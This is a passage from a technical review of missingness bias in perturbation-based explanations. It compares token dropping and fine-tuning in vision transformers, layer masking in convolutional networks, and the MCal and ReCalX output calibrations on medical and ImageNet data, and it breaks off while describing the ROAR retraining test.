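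Finally, Jain and colleagues trained a new ViT-S, dropping a random half of the patches from each picture. Retraining had made a large difference to the ResNet-50, but the new ViT-S changed its predictions at about the same rate as the original, and the results of the ablation test barely changed. They concluded that vision transformers don't need retraining when we drop tokens. Skipping it would save about 20 hours of training on four graphics processors and, more importantly, the explanation would describe the original model and not a replacement.

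### What fine-tuning adds

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, reached a different conclusion. They used ViT-Base, a larger vision transformer, on three datasets: ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet), MURA (bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal), and pictures of 37 pet breeds.

They fine-tuned a copy $g$ of each classifier $f$ to handle missing patches. At each step they drew the number of visible patches uniformly between 0 and 196, chose that many patches at random, and hid the others with attention masking in every layer. They then adjusted the copy to reduce

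$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr)$$

The copy thus learns to match the original model's probabilities for the full picture, without using the labels. By the same argument as for training on labels, the best possible copy outputs $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]$, the original model's average prediction over all plausible completions of the picture.

Covert and colleagues used the same divergence to compare ways of removing random patches. They tested a model without fine-tuning, using attention masking before and after the softmax, setting the patches to zero, setting their tokens to zero, and inserting random patches from other pictures. They also tested two fine-tuned copies, one with attention masking and one with patches set to zero.

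The measure separates lost information from the effect of the removal method. Write $\bar f(x_S)$ for the ideal average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]$. When the choice of patches doesn't depend on the picture, the average divergence splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(X)\,\|\,g(X_S)\bigr) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(X)\,\|\,\bar f(X_S)\bigr)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\bar f(X_S)\,\|\,g(X_S)\bigr)}_{\text{distance from the ideal}}$$

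The first term depends only on the original model and on which patches are visible, so it is the same for every removal method. If two methods differ at the same removal rate, the difference comes entirely from the second term. We can therefore see which method is closer to the ideal prediction without knowing that prediction.

When less than a quarter of the patches were missing, most methods did well, particularly on ImageNette, where the objects are large. As more patches were removed, the methods without fine-tuning, including attention masking, gave predictions further from the original ones. The two fine-tuned copies did best at every removal rate on every dataset. The original transformers therefore still had a measurable missingness bias at high removal rates, even though no masked pixel entered the computation.

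Fine-tuning also nearly erased the difference between the removal methods. The copy trained with patches set to zero did about as well as the one trained with attention masking, so a transformer can evidently learn to treat a fixed patch as missing input.

The two studies differ in what they measured. Jain and colleagues mainly counted changed predictions, and a model can become much less confident without changing its prediction. If the probability of "beagle" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the top class stays the same, but LIME and SHAP register a drop of 0.40. This difference in measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because Covert and colleagues report similar results for accuracy.

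How the two teams trained on missing patches may also matter. Jain and colleagues always removed half of the patches in training. If ViT-S could already handle half a picture, this training would have improved it little, and it included no nearly empty pictures. Covert and colleagues trained on every removal rate. They also used the same divergence for training and evaluation, which gives the fine-tuned copies an advantage in the comparison, though the decomposition shows that a lower value is closer to the ideal.

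### Shapley values from a fine-tuned transformer

Nearly empty pictures matter more for Shapley values than one might expect. Covert and colleagues trained a second vision transformer, the explainer, to output the Shapley values $\phi_i$ of all 196 patches at once. The explainer never sees a correct Shapley value. Each training step draws a set $S$ of visible patches and reduces

$$\Bigl(g_c(x_S) - g_c(x_\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

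where $g_c(x_\varnothing)$ is the classifier's output with every patch hidden. The scores of the visible patches should add up to the change that those patches make together. Covert and colleagues prove that the scores approach the exact Shapley values as this loss, averaged over pictures and sets, approaches its minimum, provided that all 196 scores also add up to the difference between the full picture and the empty one.

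The proof requires training to draw the number of visible patches, $k$, with probability proportional to $1/(k(196-k))$. A single visible patch is therefore about 49 times as likely as 98, and about 40% of the draws hide more than three quarters of the picture. The transformers without fine-tuning did badly at these removal rates, so an explainer trained with them would have learned their errors.

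With the fine-tuned classifier, Covert and colleagues deleted patches from the most to the least important and measured the area under the curve of the true class's probability, where lower is better. On ImageNette, the explainer scored 0.691, compared with 0.779 for the best competing method and 0.951 for a random order. The gap was larger on MURA, where the three scores were 0.307, 0.537 and 0.847. Grad-CAM (0.937) and SmoothGrad (0.942) were barely better than a random order on ImageNette.

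The explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 runs of the classifier, but it needs only one run of its own network per picture. A KernelSHAP estimate from only a few thousand runs would be far from converged on such a classifier.

We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement in the explanations comes from fine-tuning the classifier. The deletion test also used the fine-tuned classifier, and the explainer was trained to predict that classifier's outputs on incomplete pictures, so the explainer had an advantage over methods based on attention or gradients. The comparison of removal methods is better evidence for fine-tuning because it doesn't depend on any explanation.

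### Attention masks on medical images

Sridhar and colleagues also tested leaving patches out, with less favourable results. They trained the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on three kinds of medical images and, following Jain and colleagues, modified it to accept attention masks. The table gives their measure of missingness bias, a KL divergence averaged over removal rates.

| Images | Black patches | Attention masks | Fine-tuned on masked images |
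|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.027 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

Attention masks reduced the bias by 12% on the chest X-rays and 18% on the breast tissue, but increased it by 19% on the brain scans. Fine-tuning on images with about half the patches removed reduced the bias by 84% to 99%. For scale, a model with two equally common classes would have a divergence of 0.14 nats if masking shifted its predictions from 50/50 to about 76/24.

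The measure also rises when a model rightly falls back on the most common class, but that is unlikely to explain much of this result. With the same patches removed, the fine-tuned model still predicted classes at almost the same frequencies, so the remaining patches must have held enough information to do so. The measure does not show whether the fine-tuned model's individual predictions were right.

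Several differences could explain why attention masks helped so little here and so much on ImageNet:

- **The comparison.** Jain and colleagues compared dropped tokens mainly with a ResNet-50 that saw black squares. Sridhar and colleagues compared attention masks with black patches in the same transformer, which leaves less room for improvement. The fairer comparison on ImageNet is between dropped tokens and black patches in ViT-S, and there the gain was also smaller.
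- **The removal rate.** The averages cover rates from 0 to 15/16. Covert and colleagues found that transformers without fine-tuning have the most trouble at high rates, and these contribute heavily to an average over the whole range.
- **The images.** Brain scans normally contain large black areas, so black patches may be less strange to a model trained on them than a picture with most of its tokens missing. That would explain why attention masks did worse than black patches there.
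- **The training.** Random crops of ImageNet photographs often cut off part of the object, so a network gets some practice with incomplete evidence. Medical scans tend to show the same anatomy in the same place, and a network that trains on them may come to depend on seeing all of it.
- **The implementation.** An attention mask is only equivalent to deletion if it acts before the softmax in every layer. Sridhar and colleagues describe theirs only as a "non-trivial modification", so a difference in detail is possible.

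No experiment has isolated any of these by changing one factor at a time. Still, on both CheXpert and MURA, which are X-ray datasets, masking the attention of an ordinary transformer was not enough, and training on incomplete images worked much better.

Pretraining could help a transformer handle missing patches. In a masked autoencoder, a method that Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021, the main network receives only a quarter of an image's patches, and a smaller network learns to reconstruct the rest from its output. A transformer pretrained this way has seen many images with missing patches. But it is normally then trained as a classifier on complete images, and it may lose some of its ability to handle incomplete ones. RoBERTa was pretrained with MASK tokens, yet it still failed on fully masked texts after ordinary fine-tuning.

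Anyone explaining a particular transformer can test whether its predictions on masked images are reliable. The test is to fine-tune a copy on random masks, then measure how far each model's masked predictions diverge from the original's predictions on the full image at each removal rate. If the two curves coincide, fine-tuning has corrected nothing. If they separate at, say, 60% removed, the original's masked predictions are unreliable from that rate upward.

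### Layer masking for convolutional networks

A convolutional network has no tokens to delete, but Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking confines its computation to the visible region. Every layer receives a grid of values $x$ and a mask $m$, which is 1 at visible positions and 0 at hidden ones.

At the edge of a hidden region, the filters cover some visible and some hidden positions. Discarding their outputs would make the visible region shrink with every layer until nothing was left. Keeping the outputs but filling the hidden positions with zeros would create artificial edges. For example, if a row reads 6, 6, hidden, hidden, a filter that subtracts each value from its left neighbour outputs 6 where the zeros begin.

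Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore fill the rim of the hidden region before each such layer, a step they call neighbour padding. Each hidden position next to the visible region gets the average of its visible neighbours. Each position in the next ring then gets the average of its neighbours, including those just filled, and so on until the rim is as wide as the filter. The row becomes 6, 6, 6, 6, which removes the artificial edge.

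For a layer $g$ whose filters are $k$ positions wide, the whole step is

$$g_m(x, m) = \bigl(g(\text{Pad}_k(x, m)),\ \text{MaxPool}_k(m)\bigr)$$

The second part updates the mask. An output position counts as visible if at least one visible position lay under the filter. Other operations need their own rules:

- Operations on single values, such as setting negative numbers to zero, leave the mask unchanged.
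- Where the network adds the outputs of two paths, a position stays visible only if it is visible in both.
- Near its end, a ResNet-50 averages each feature over a grid of 7 × 7 positions. Layer masking averages over the visible ones only, so with 20 visible positions it divides their sum by 20 and not by 49.

Layer masking replaces the hidden pixels with zeros at the start, so their original values cannot influence the output. When nothing is hidden, the network behaves exactly as before. Layer masking therefore meets both requirements for an ideal replacement, but its predictions can still be wrong, and the hidden region is not entirely left out.

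The updating rule makes small holes shrink. In a ResNet-50, a single hidden patch of 16 × 16 pixels would cover 4 × 4 positions after the first convolution and pooling layers if it shrank only in proportion to the image. Because the filters in these layers reach across the patch's edges, only one of the 16 positions is still marked as hidden. The network treats the other 15 as visible, with values that come partly from the padding. For small holes, layer masking is therefore closer to smoothly continuing the surroundings than to deleting the patch.

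A ResNet-50 with layer masking still kept its ImageNet accuracy above 70% when up to half of the 16 × 16 patches were removed at random. The next table gives its accuracy averaged over all removal rates.

| Parts removed | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 squares | 57.7% | 48.4% | 70.3% |
| SLIC superpixels | 54.2% | 29.4% | 75.6% |
| Quickshift superpixels | 55.1% | 15.9% | 80.6% |

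Every row now has the expected order, and removing the most salient parts first does the most damage. The reversal seen with black squares is gone, which supports the view that the mask's maze-like pattern caused it.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested which parts of layer masking matter. Averaged over all the ways of dividing the picture and all three orders, accuracy was 38.8% with black masks and 56.0% with layer masking. Replacing neighbour padding with zeros reduced layer masking's accuracy to 45.0%, so most of the gain depends on avoiding the artificial edges. Using layer masking only in the first two residual blocks (groups of layers near the input) gave an accuracy of 51.0%, which preserved about 70% of the gain.

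Layer masking also improved LIME explanations. The researchers computed explanations for 512 pictures, replaced the 20 highest-ranked parts of each with grey, and measured the remaining accuracy, where lower is better. For square patches, accuracy was 70.1% with explanations based on black masks, 60.9% with grey masks and 33.4% with layer masking. Testing with grey should have favoured the explanations based on grey masks. The advantage of layer masking therefore cannot come from an artefact shared with the test, as it could in most comparisons of this kind.

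The explanations based on layer masking also overlapped more with the object in the picture, though this is weaker evidence of their accuracy.

DeiT vision transformers, which are trained with strong data augmentation, were still more robust to missing patches than a ResNet-50 with layer masking. Training a ResNet-50 on images with grey areas also greatly reduced the damage from masks. When Balasubramanian and Feizi hid whole objects from the network trained this way, its average accuracy with grey or black masks was at least as high as with layer masking.

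Training with grey areas made the network robust to grey patches, but it still used the outline of the mask. For classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and megaliths, its accuracy fell less with grey or black masks than with layer masking. Layer masking is probably the better choice for hiding a single object precisely, because it works on individual pixels and can separate two objects that share a patch.

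### Where dropping fails

Token dropping works in the standard vision transformer because each token initially contains only its own patch and the later layers accept any set of tokens. Some other transformers pass the image through convolutions before forming tokens, which mixes some of each patch's content into neighbouring tokens. Deleting a token then leaves some of its patch's content behind. To remove it all, we would have to remove the pixels before the convolutions, which brings back the problem of what to put in their place.

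Some vision transformers, such as Swin, merge each group of 2 × 2 neighbouring tokens into one as the image passes through the network, which requires a complete grid. An attention mask can still hide a token within a layer, but the merging step then needs a rule for groups with one, two or three tokens missing. Any such rule, like the padding in layer masking, produces values that may not have occurred during training.

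Token dropping also doesn't suit explanation methods that hide patches partially. The learned masks of Fong and Vedaldi need visibilities $m_i$ between 0 and 1, whereas a token is either present or absent. Jain and colleagues therefore tested that method only on the ResNet-50. In principle, one could add $\ln m_i$ to a token's attention scores, which multiplies the exponential of each score by $m_i$. In the example with three tokens, a visibility of 0.5 would lower the third weight from 0.090 to 0.047, and a visibility of 0 would remove the token. But the network would not have been trained on partially visible tokens either.

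Other kinds of models can respond badly even when we leave inputs out using a built-in method. Sridhar and colleagues tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice medical questions, comparing attention masks with replacing words by the string "UNKWORDS". They also tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and works on tables of data, comparing its native handling of missing values with filling in each column's mean.

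| Model and dataset | Usual stand-in | Built-in option | Retrained on masked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MedQA | 0.161 | 0.027 | 0.170 |
| Llama, MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.140 | 0.152 |
| XGBoost, PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.081 | 0.006 |
| XGBoost, Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.006 |
| XGBoost, CTG (fetal heart monitoring) | 0.106 | 0.285 | 0.007 |

On the language model, attention masks reduced the bias even more than retraining did, and by a wide margin on MedQA. This may be partly because "UNKWORDS" is such an odd replacement for removed text that there is a lot to gain by avoiding it. But on two of the three tabular datasets, XGBoost's built-in option for missing values more than doubled the bias.

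XGBoost's handling of missing values is a likely explanation. Each split in a tree sends an example left or right by comparing one value with a threshold. If the value is missing, the example follows a default branch, which is set during training to whichever branch worked best for examples that lacked the value. If no training example lacked it, the data provide no basis for choosing the default.

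Suppose a tree sends 80% of patients left, where it predicts "benign" with a probability of 0.9, and 20% right, where the probability is 0.2. If we know nothing about the missing value, the sensible prediction is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the tree sends missing values right by default, every patient with a missing value gets 0.2. Filling in the column's mean instead would probably send them left and give 0.9, which is much closer to 0.76.

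## Correcting the outputs of a model left unchanged

Masked training changes a model's weights, and attention masks require access to its layers. Someone who uses a commercial model over the internet often can't do either. Two recent methods need only the model's outputs. Each fits a small formula that corrects the output for a masked input. Both work on the logits, the raw class scores that the softmax turns into probabilities.

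### A linear map on the logits

MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, takes the list of logits $z$ that the model computes for a masked input and replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

For a model with $m$ classes, $W$ is an $m \times m$ table of weights and $b$ is a list of $m$ constants. Each corrected logit is therefore a weighted sum of all the original logits plus a constant. The fitting goes as follows:

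1. Run the model on complete inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Mask random parts of the same inputs at one removal rate and record the logits.
3. Adjust $W$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, with the class from step 1 as the correct answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other removal rates, so that each has its own $W$ and $b$.

When an explanation method later queries the model, MCal applies the map whose removal rate is closest to that of the query. MCal needs no labels, because it learns from the model's predictions. The brain scans have four classes (three types of tumor and "no tumor"), so each map has 20 adjustable numbers. In a test with datasets of different sizes, every fit took five seconds or less.

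Sridhar and colleagues illustrate the correction with a masked scan to which the model assigns a 70% probability of being healthy. The correction lowers this to 40%, which changes the prediction to "tumor". In a two-class model, shifting one logit by a constant is enough to do this. The "healthy" logit starts out $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ above the "tumor" logit, and lowering it by 1.25 gives 40%. But the same constant applies to every scan at that removal rate, so any scan with a "healthy" probability between 50% and 78% before the correction is now classified as "tumor", whether or not it shows one.

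The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so any local minimum is also a global one. Sridhar and colleagues' conclusion that training always arrives at the same optimal solution is slightly too strong, however. The best $b$ is not unique, because adding the same number to every entry leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a linear map can separate the training examples perfectly, there is no finite optimum, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. This is likely when there are many classes and few examples. In such cases, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a penalty on large weights, or a $W$ with non-zero entries only on its diagonal, which needs $2m$ numbers instead of $m^2 + m$.

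MCal also fits a map at a removal rate of zero, where perfect separation is certain because the complete input's logits already determine the predicted class. Multiplying all the logits by ever larger numbers brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A scan's predicted tumor probability of 60% then moves toward 100%, by an amount that depends on when training stops. Using the model's full probabilities as the target, as Covert and colleagues did when they fine-tuned their vision transformer, would avoid this and keep the loss convex.

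### Results on medical data

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on the three models and eight medical datasets described earlier. They increased the removal rate in steps of 1/16 for images and 1/10 for the other data. The table gives their measure of missingness bias, the KL divergence between class frequencies on masked and clean inputs, averaged over removal rates.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Other replacement | Retrained | Temperature | Platt scaling | MCal |
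|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | **0.0007** | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.165 | 0.202 | **0.0088** |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.186 | 0.166 | **0.0043** |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.157 | 0.095 | **0.0009** |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.781 | 0.113 | **0.0090** |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.117 | 0.119 | **0.0050** |
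| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.102 | 0.108 | **0.00002** |
| CTG | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.106 | 0.092 | **0.0034** |

"Other replacement" means filling the removed parts of an image with the mean colour instead of black, and deleting words from text instead of overwriting them. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number. Platt scaling, in the version used here, multiplies each class's logit by its own factor and adds its own constant, without using the other classes' logits.

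MCal reduced the measure by at least about 94% on all eight datasets and got the lowest value on seven. On the eighth, the brain scans, retraining got a value one-eleventh of MCal's.

The comparison favours MCal in one respect. MCal had a separate map for every removal rate, while the retrained model was a single network trained with each part of the input masked with probability one half. For a picture of 196 patches, this nearly always masks between 70 and 126. The evaluation masks up to 15/16 of the patches, or about 184, which the retrained network almost never saw in training. When Sridhar and colleagues used a single map for all rates, it typically did worse than retraining. With longer training on the tabular datasets, retraining also beat the full version of MCal in some cases. Retraining on the whole range of removal rates, as Madsen and colleagues and Covert and colleagues did,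 would be a stronger baseline.

Some entries in the table are hard to explain. Dividing all logits by a positive number can't change which is largest, so the temperature column should match the uncorrected one. It nearly does, except on MedMCQA, where 0.781 is about four times the uncorrected value. The calculation may contain an error, or the fitted temperature may have become negative, which would reverse the order of the classes. The replacement and uncorrected results should also match on tabular data, since both use the column mean, yet the values are 0.144 and 0.102 on Breast Cancer and 0.070 and 0.106 on CTG. If this is random variation, small differences such as 0.0050 against 0.0056 on PhysioNet mean little. MCal's advantage over the uncorrected model is far too large for such variation to matter.

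Sridhar and colleagues also computed LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scans before and after correction with a single map. Sufficiency fell, which is an improvement. Comprehensiveness, which they call sensitivity, also fell. They count this as a gain in robustness, but by the usual standard for explanations, lower comprehensiveness is worse. Both scores fall when masks of any kind change a model's confidence less, so these results don't show that the explanations now rank the patches better. Comparing the explanations with random rankings on the corrected model would help settle this.

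The changes in individual examples look plausible. On the scans, LIME gave less importance to patches near the border, where tumors are rarer. A case study with GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, used a question about which of four drugs a patient had received. After correction, "hematuria" (blood in the urine, a typical side effect of the drug cyclophosphamide) gained importance and the anatomical term "suprapubic" lost some. Sridhar and colleagues say that medical experts would still have to check such changes. The method also needs logits, which some commercial services don't provide.

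### Whether the bias is superficial

Sridhar and colleagues conclude from these results that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the model's outputs rather than a deep flaw in how it represents its inputs. This can be true only if the masked logits still contain the evidence in some displaced form.

In their synthetic example of such a case, three classes form three clusters of outputs, and masking pulls one cluster toward another class's corner. A linear map moves the clusters back, and accuracy rises from 59.33% to 93%. But masking could also merge the clusters. If a scan with a tumor and a scan without one produce the same logits once masked, every map gives them the same corrected output. MCal receives only the logits and the removal rate, so it can't recover evidence that an earlier layer has discarded.

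The KL measure doesn't reliably distinguish displaced clusters from merged ones, because it depends only on class frequencies. A model that ignored the scans and guessed "tumor" at random, as often as the original predicts it on clean scans, would score a perfect zero. MCal's loss also aims almost directly at this measure. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each constant $b_c$ is zero, which gives

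$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{corrected probability of class } c\bigr] = \text{share of clean inputs for which the model predicts } c$$

The average probabilities on the masked training inputs therefore match the clean frequencies exactly, however much evidence the logits contain.

Correction doesn't always produce a low score, because the measure counts top classes instead of averaging probabilities. If the masked logits contain no information, the best map always favours the more common class and the score is high, as in the earlier example of completely hidden scans. With unequal classes, a low score therefore requires corrected outputs that vary between inputs. With two equally common classes, the best map returns values so close to 50% that tiny fluctuations decide the top class. The top classes can then split nearly 50/50, giving a low score even though the predictions are no better than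 coin flips.

The exam questions may be close to this situation. Their classes are the answer letters, which are presumably correct about equally often. If masking makes a language model favour one letter, a constant per letter can remove that preference without restoring any medical knowledge.

Accuracy on masked inputs is better evidence, because a correct prediction requires information about the individual input. Sridhar and colleagues report that both versions of MCal improved accuracy at all removal rates, but they also describe the corrected and uncorrected accuracies as comparable. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that accuracy may occasionally fall because MCal also learns from the model's mistakes. The class frequencies therefore improved much more than accuracy did. Part of the bias on these datasets seems to be a shift that a linear map can reverse, but the experiments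 don't show how much evidence the networks had lost.

Sridhar and colleagues tested only medical data and acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct this way in some kinds of models. An ImageNet classifier would be a harder test. On images with scattered squares removed, layer masking raised the average accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 18.1% to 57.7%. If a linear map on the logits came close to 57.7%, it would be fair to call the bias in that network superficial. With 1,000 classes, though, each map would have about a million parameters and need many more examples to fit.

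### One temperature per band of removal rates

ReCalX, the method of Decker and colleagues, makes a smaller change. It divides all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$f_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature $T = 1$. At $T = 2$ they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at $T = 0.5$ they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The model becomes less confident as the temperature rises, but the order of the classes never changes.

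Ordinary temperature scaling fits a single $T$ on complete inputs. ReCalX divides the removal rates into bands and fits one temperature for each. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) describes the first version of the method, which uses ten bands. The fit uses 200 labelled examples, with ten random masks per example in each band. It chooses the temperature that minimises cross-entropy on the true labels, whereas MCal's target is the model's own clean prediction.

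#### Why calibration matters for importance

The case for ReCalX rests on a formula for how much a set of features helps a model across a whole dataset. Let $L(S)$ be the average cross-entropy loss when only the features in $S$ are visible. The predictive power of $S$ is the reduction in loss compared with an input where everything is masked, $v(S) = L(\varnothing) - L(S)$. Decker and colleagues show that

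$$v(S) = \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing)}_{\text{baseline bias}} + \underbrace{I(f_S; Y)}_{\text{information}} - \underbrace{CE(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

where $P_Y$ is the frequency of each class, $f_\varnothing$ is the output with everything masked, and $f_S$ is the output with $S$ visible. The formula follows from splitting each loss into the uncertainty that remains about the label and the penalty for stating the wrong probabilities. In this form, it requires a fixed fill such as black. A fully blurred picture still reveals something about its class, which would have to be subtracted.

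The baseline bias is the penalty for a poor prediction when the whole input is hidden. Suppose half of all scans are healthy, but the model gives "healthy" a probability of 0.9 for a black image. The bias is then $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$ nats. If revealing an empty corner of the scan moves the output to 0.5 for every scan, the corner gets credit for all 0.51 nats, even though it contains no information about the diagnosis.

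The information term is the mutual information between the output and the true label, which measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero if the output is always the same, and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for two equally common classes.

The calibration error is the average KL divergence between the actual class frequencies among inputs that get the same output and the probabilities in that output. If a model gives a group of scans a 90% probability of being healthy but only 70% of them are, those scans contribute a divergence of about 0.15 nats. This error makes a useful set of features look less useful than it is.

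If the model is calibrated for every set of visible features, the first and last terms are zero and $v(S)$ equals the information term, which Decker and colleagues call the idealised predictive power. This term measures only the information about the label that remains in the masked network's output, and the visible features may contain much more. For example, a network that gives the same output for every masked picture is perfectly calibrated if that output matches the class frequencies, but the output gives no information about any picture's label. Changing the temperature would not raise the 0.5% accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 that Hooker and colleagues tested on masked pictures. At best, it would lower the network's confidence to match that accuracy.

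#### Calibration, stability and global importance

Decker and colleagues measured the calibration error of four ImageNet classifiers on at least 5,000 new pictures. DenseNet121 is a convolutional network, and SigLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. The table gives the largest error at any removal rate.

| Model | Zeros, uncorrected | Zeros, one temperature | Zeros, ReCalX | Blur, uncorrected | Blur, ReCalX |
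|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 | 0.416 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

ReCalX reduced the largest error by 80% to 97%. A single temperature fitted on complete pictures reduced the error much less, and increased it for the vision transformer, so good calibration on ordinary inputs doesn't carry over to masked ones. The error usually grew with the removal rate, but the ResNet-50 was least reliable when only a small part of the picture was masked. On four tabular datasets with two networks each, the reduction ranged from 7% to 92%. A few hundred examples were enough for most of the improvement, and using more than ten bands added little.

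The average sensitivity of explanations to tiny changes in the input also fell, and the maximum sensitivity sometimes fell more. For KernelSHAP on DenseNet121, maximum sensitivity fell from 2.65 to 1.54 when zeros replaced the removed parts. For the same network, it hardly changed, from 0.777 to 0.776, when the explanation method removed one part at a time. Stability may be necessary for a good explanation, but it is not sufficient, because a method that returned the same scores for every picture would be perfectly stable.

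To rank features by global importance, Decker and colleagues averaged Shapley values over 1,000 examples from each tabular dataset. They then removed the highest-ranked features, trained new models on the rest, and measured how much the loss increased. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the corrected ranking and by 24% with the original one. Wherever the two rankings differed, the corrected one led to the larger increase. This is stronger evidence than a sufficiency score because the test doesn't score the rankings with the original model's masked predictions, which contain artefacts. But it measures how useful the features are to newly trained models, and the original model may have relied on others.

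The first paper on ReCalX instead compared explanations for 200 ImageNet pictures with the regions that people consider important. The rank correlation for Shapley values rose from 0.164 to 0.240 on a DenseNet and from 0.126 to 0.172 on a vision transformer. For LIME, the gains were only 0.007 to 0.017. The share of positive importance that fell on the labelled object also rose, by at most 2.4 percentage points. Decker and colleagues treat both measures as proxies for whether explanations highlight informative features. Neither measure can detect when a network relies on the background.

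#### The bound for a single explanation

The theory is weaker for individual explanations than for whole datasets. At 95% confidence, the second term of the bound by Decker and colleagues, $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$, is about 4.9. The left-hand side can't exceed 4, so the bound excludes nothing. The same is true at any confidence level above about 86%, where $\delta$ is below $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. Even at 50% confidence, the term is 2.4, which is tens of thousands of times larger than typical squared differences, because the scores of 196 patches add up to at most 1 and are often around 0.005 each.

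The second term also doesn't depend on the calibration error, so reducing that error to zero leaves the bound at 4.9. The ideal explanation in the bound isn't uniquely defined, because many models can be perfectly calibrated under masks, including one that always outputs the class frequencies. The bound is consistent with the idea that calibration improves individual explanations, but almost all the support for that idea comes from the formula for predictive power and from the experiments.

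### What each correction can change

ReCalX and MCal correct different errors. ReCalX uses temperature scaling, which can't change the predicted class, so it leaves a shift toward "healthy" or "maze" in place. For the masked scan with a 70% probability of being healthy, a higher temperature can lower that probability toward 50% but never below it. MCal can remove the shift because it can change the predicted class, but its one-hot targets don't ensure that the resulting probabilities are calibrated to the true labels.

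Their effects on importance scores are easiest to compare when an explanation uses the logits directly. Let $g_i^{(c)}(s)$ be the average logit of class $c$ over all sets of $s$ visible patches that include patch $i$, minus the average over those that don't. Rearranging the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_i^{(c)} = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{s=1}^{d-1} g_i^{(c)}(s)$$

where the constant is the same for every patch. ReCalX divides each $g_i^{(c)}(s)$ by the temperature for its removal rate. Rates at which the model was overconfident therefore count for less, but within each rate the patches keep their order. MCal replaces $g_i^{(c)}(s)$ with the weighted sum $\sum_k W_{ck}\, g_i^{(k)}(s)$, so the new explanation for "tumor" is a mixture of the old explanations for all the classes. The constants $b$ cancel out of every difference. If the whole bias were a fixed push toward "healthy" at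 each removal rate, MCal would correct the predictions and leave the ranking of the patches as it was, because that ranking was already right.

Because the softmax is nonlinear, both methods can reorder patches in more ways when explanations are based on probabilities. Neither method accounts for the shape or position of the mask. A black rectangle that resembles some object gets the same correction formula as the same number of scattered squares. MCal can respond to the difference only if it affects the logits, for instance by producing an unusually high score for the class that the rectangle resembles.

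Decker and colleagues consider a correction faithful to the original model if it preserves the mutual information between outputs and labels. This condition is too weak by itself, because swapping the names "tumor" and "healthy" in every output preserves all the information but reverses every diagnosis. Temperature scaling is safe because it preserves the order of the classes, a stronger property. But even ReCalX changes the model's confidence, and most importance scores measure a drop in confidence.

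Sridhar and colleagues say that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they expect people to use the altered version for the actual task. The explanation and the predictions then come from the same function. If the original stays in use, the corrected version should at least agree with it on complete inputs. Neither method ensures that the probabilities agree, because both also correct the outputs for complete inputs. Correcting only the outputs for masked inputs would solve this. The calibrator would then be part of the method for removing features, and it would meet Covert and colleagues' requirement that the output equal $f(x)$ when nothing is missing.

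Whether to correct a model's outputs on masked inputs depends on what one wants to know. Someone asking which parts of a scan indicate a tumor doesn't much need to know how the model responds to black squares it wasn't trained on. But if a faulty scanner sometimes produces images with black bands, the hospital needs to know how the model in use responds to them, and the uncorrected output shows this.

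## Retraining on masked data to test importance rankings

Hooker and colleagues train new networks on masked pictures for each importance ranking they test, so that the masks are not unfamiliar to the networks. They call this ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Networks trained on masked pictures handle them far better than ordinary networks do, so retraining should remove most of the mask's own effect. The remaining loss of accuracy should reflect lost information.

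### How ROAR works

1. Train a network on ordinary pictures.
2. Use the explanation method to score every pixel of every training and test picture, and rank the pixels within each picture.
3. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each picture with the mean value of each colour channel.
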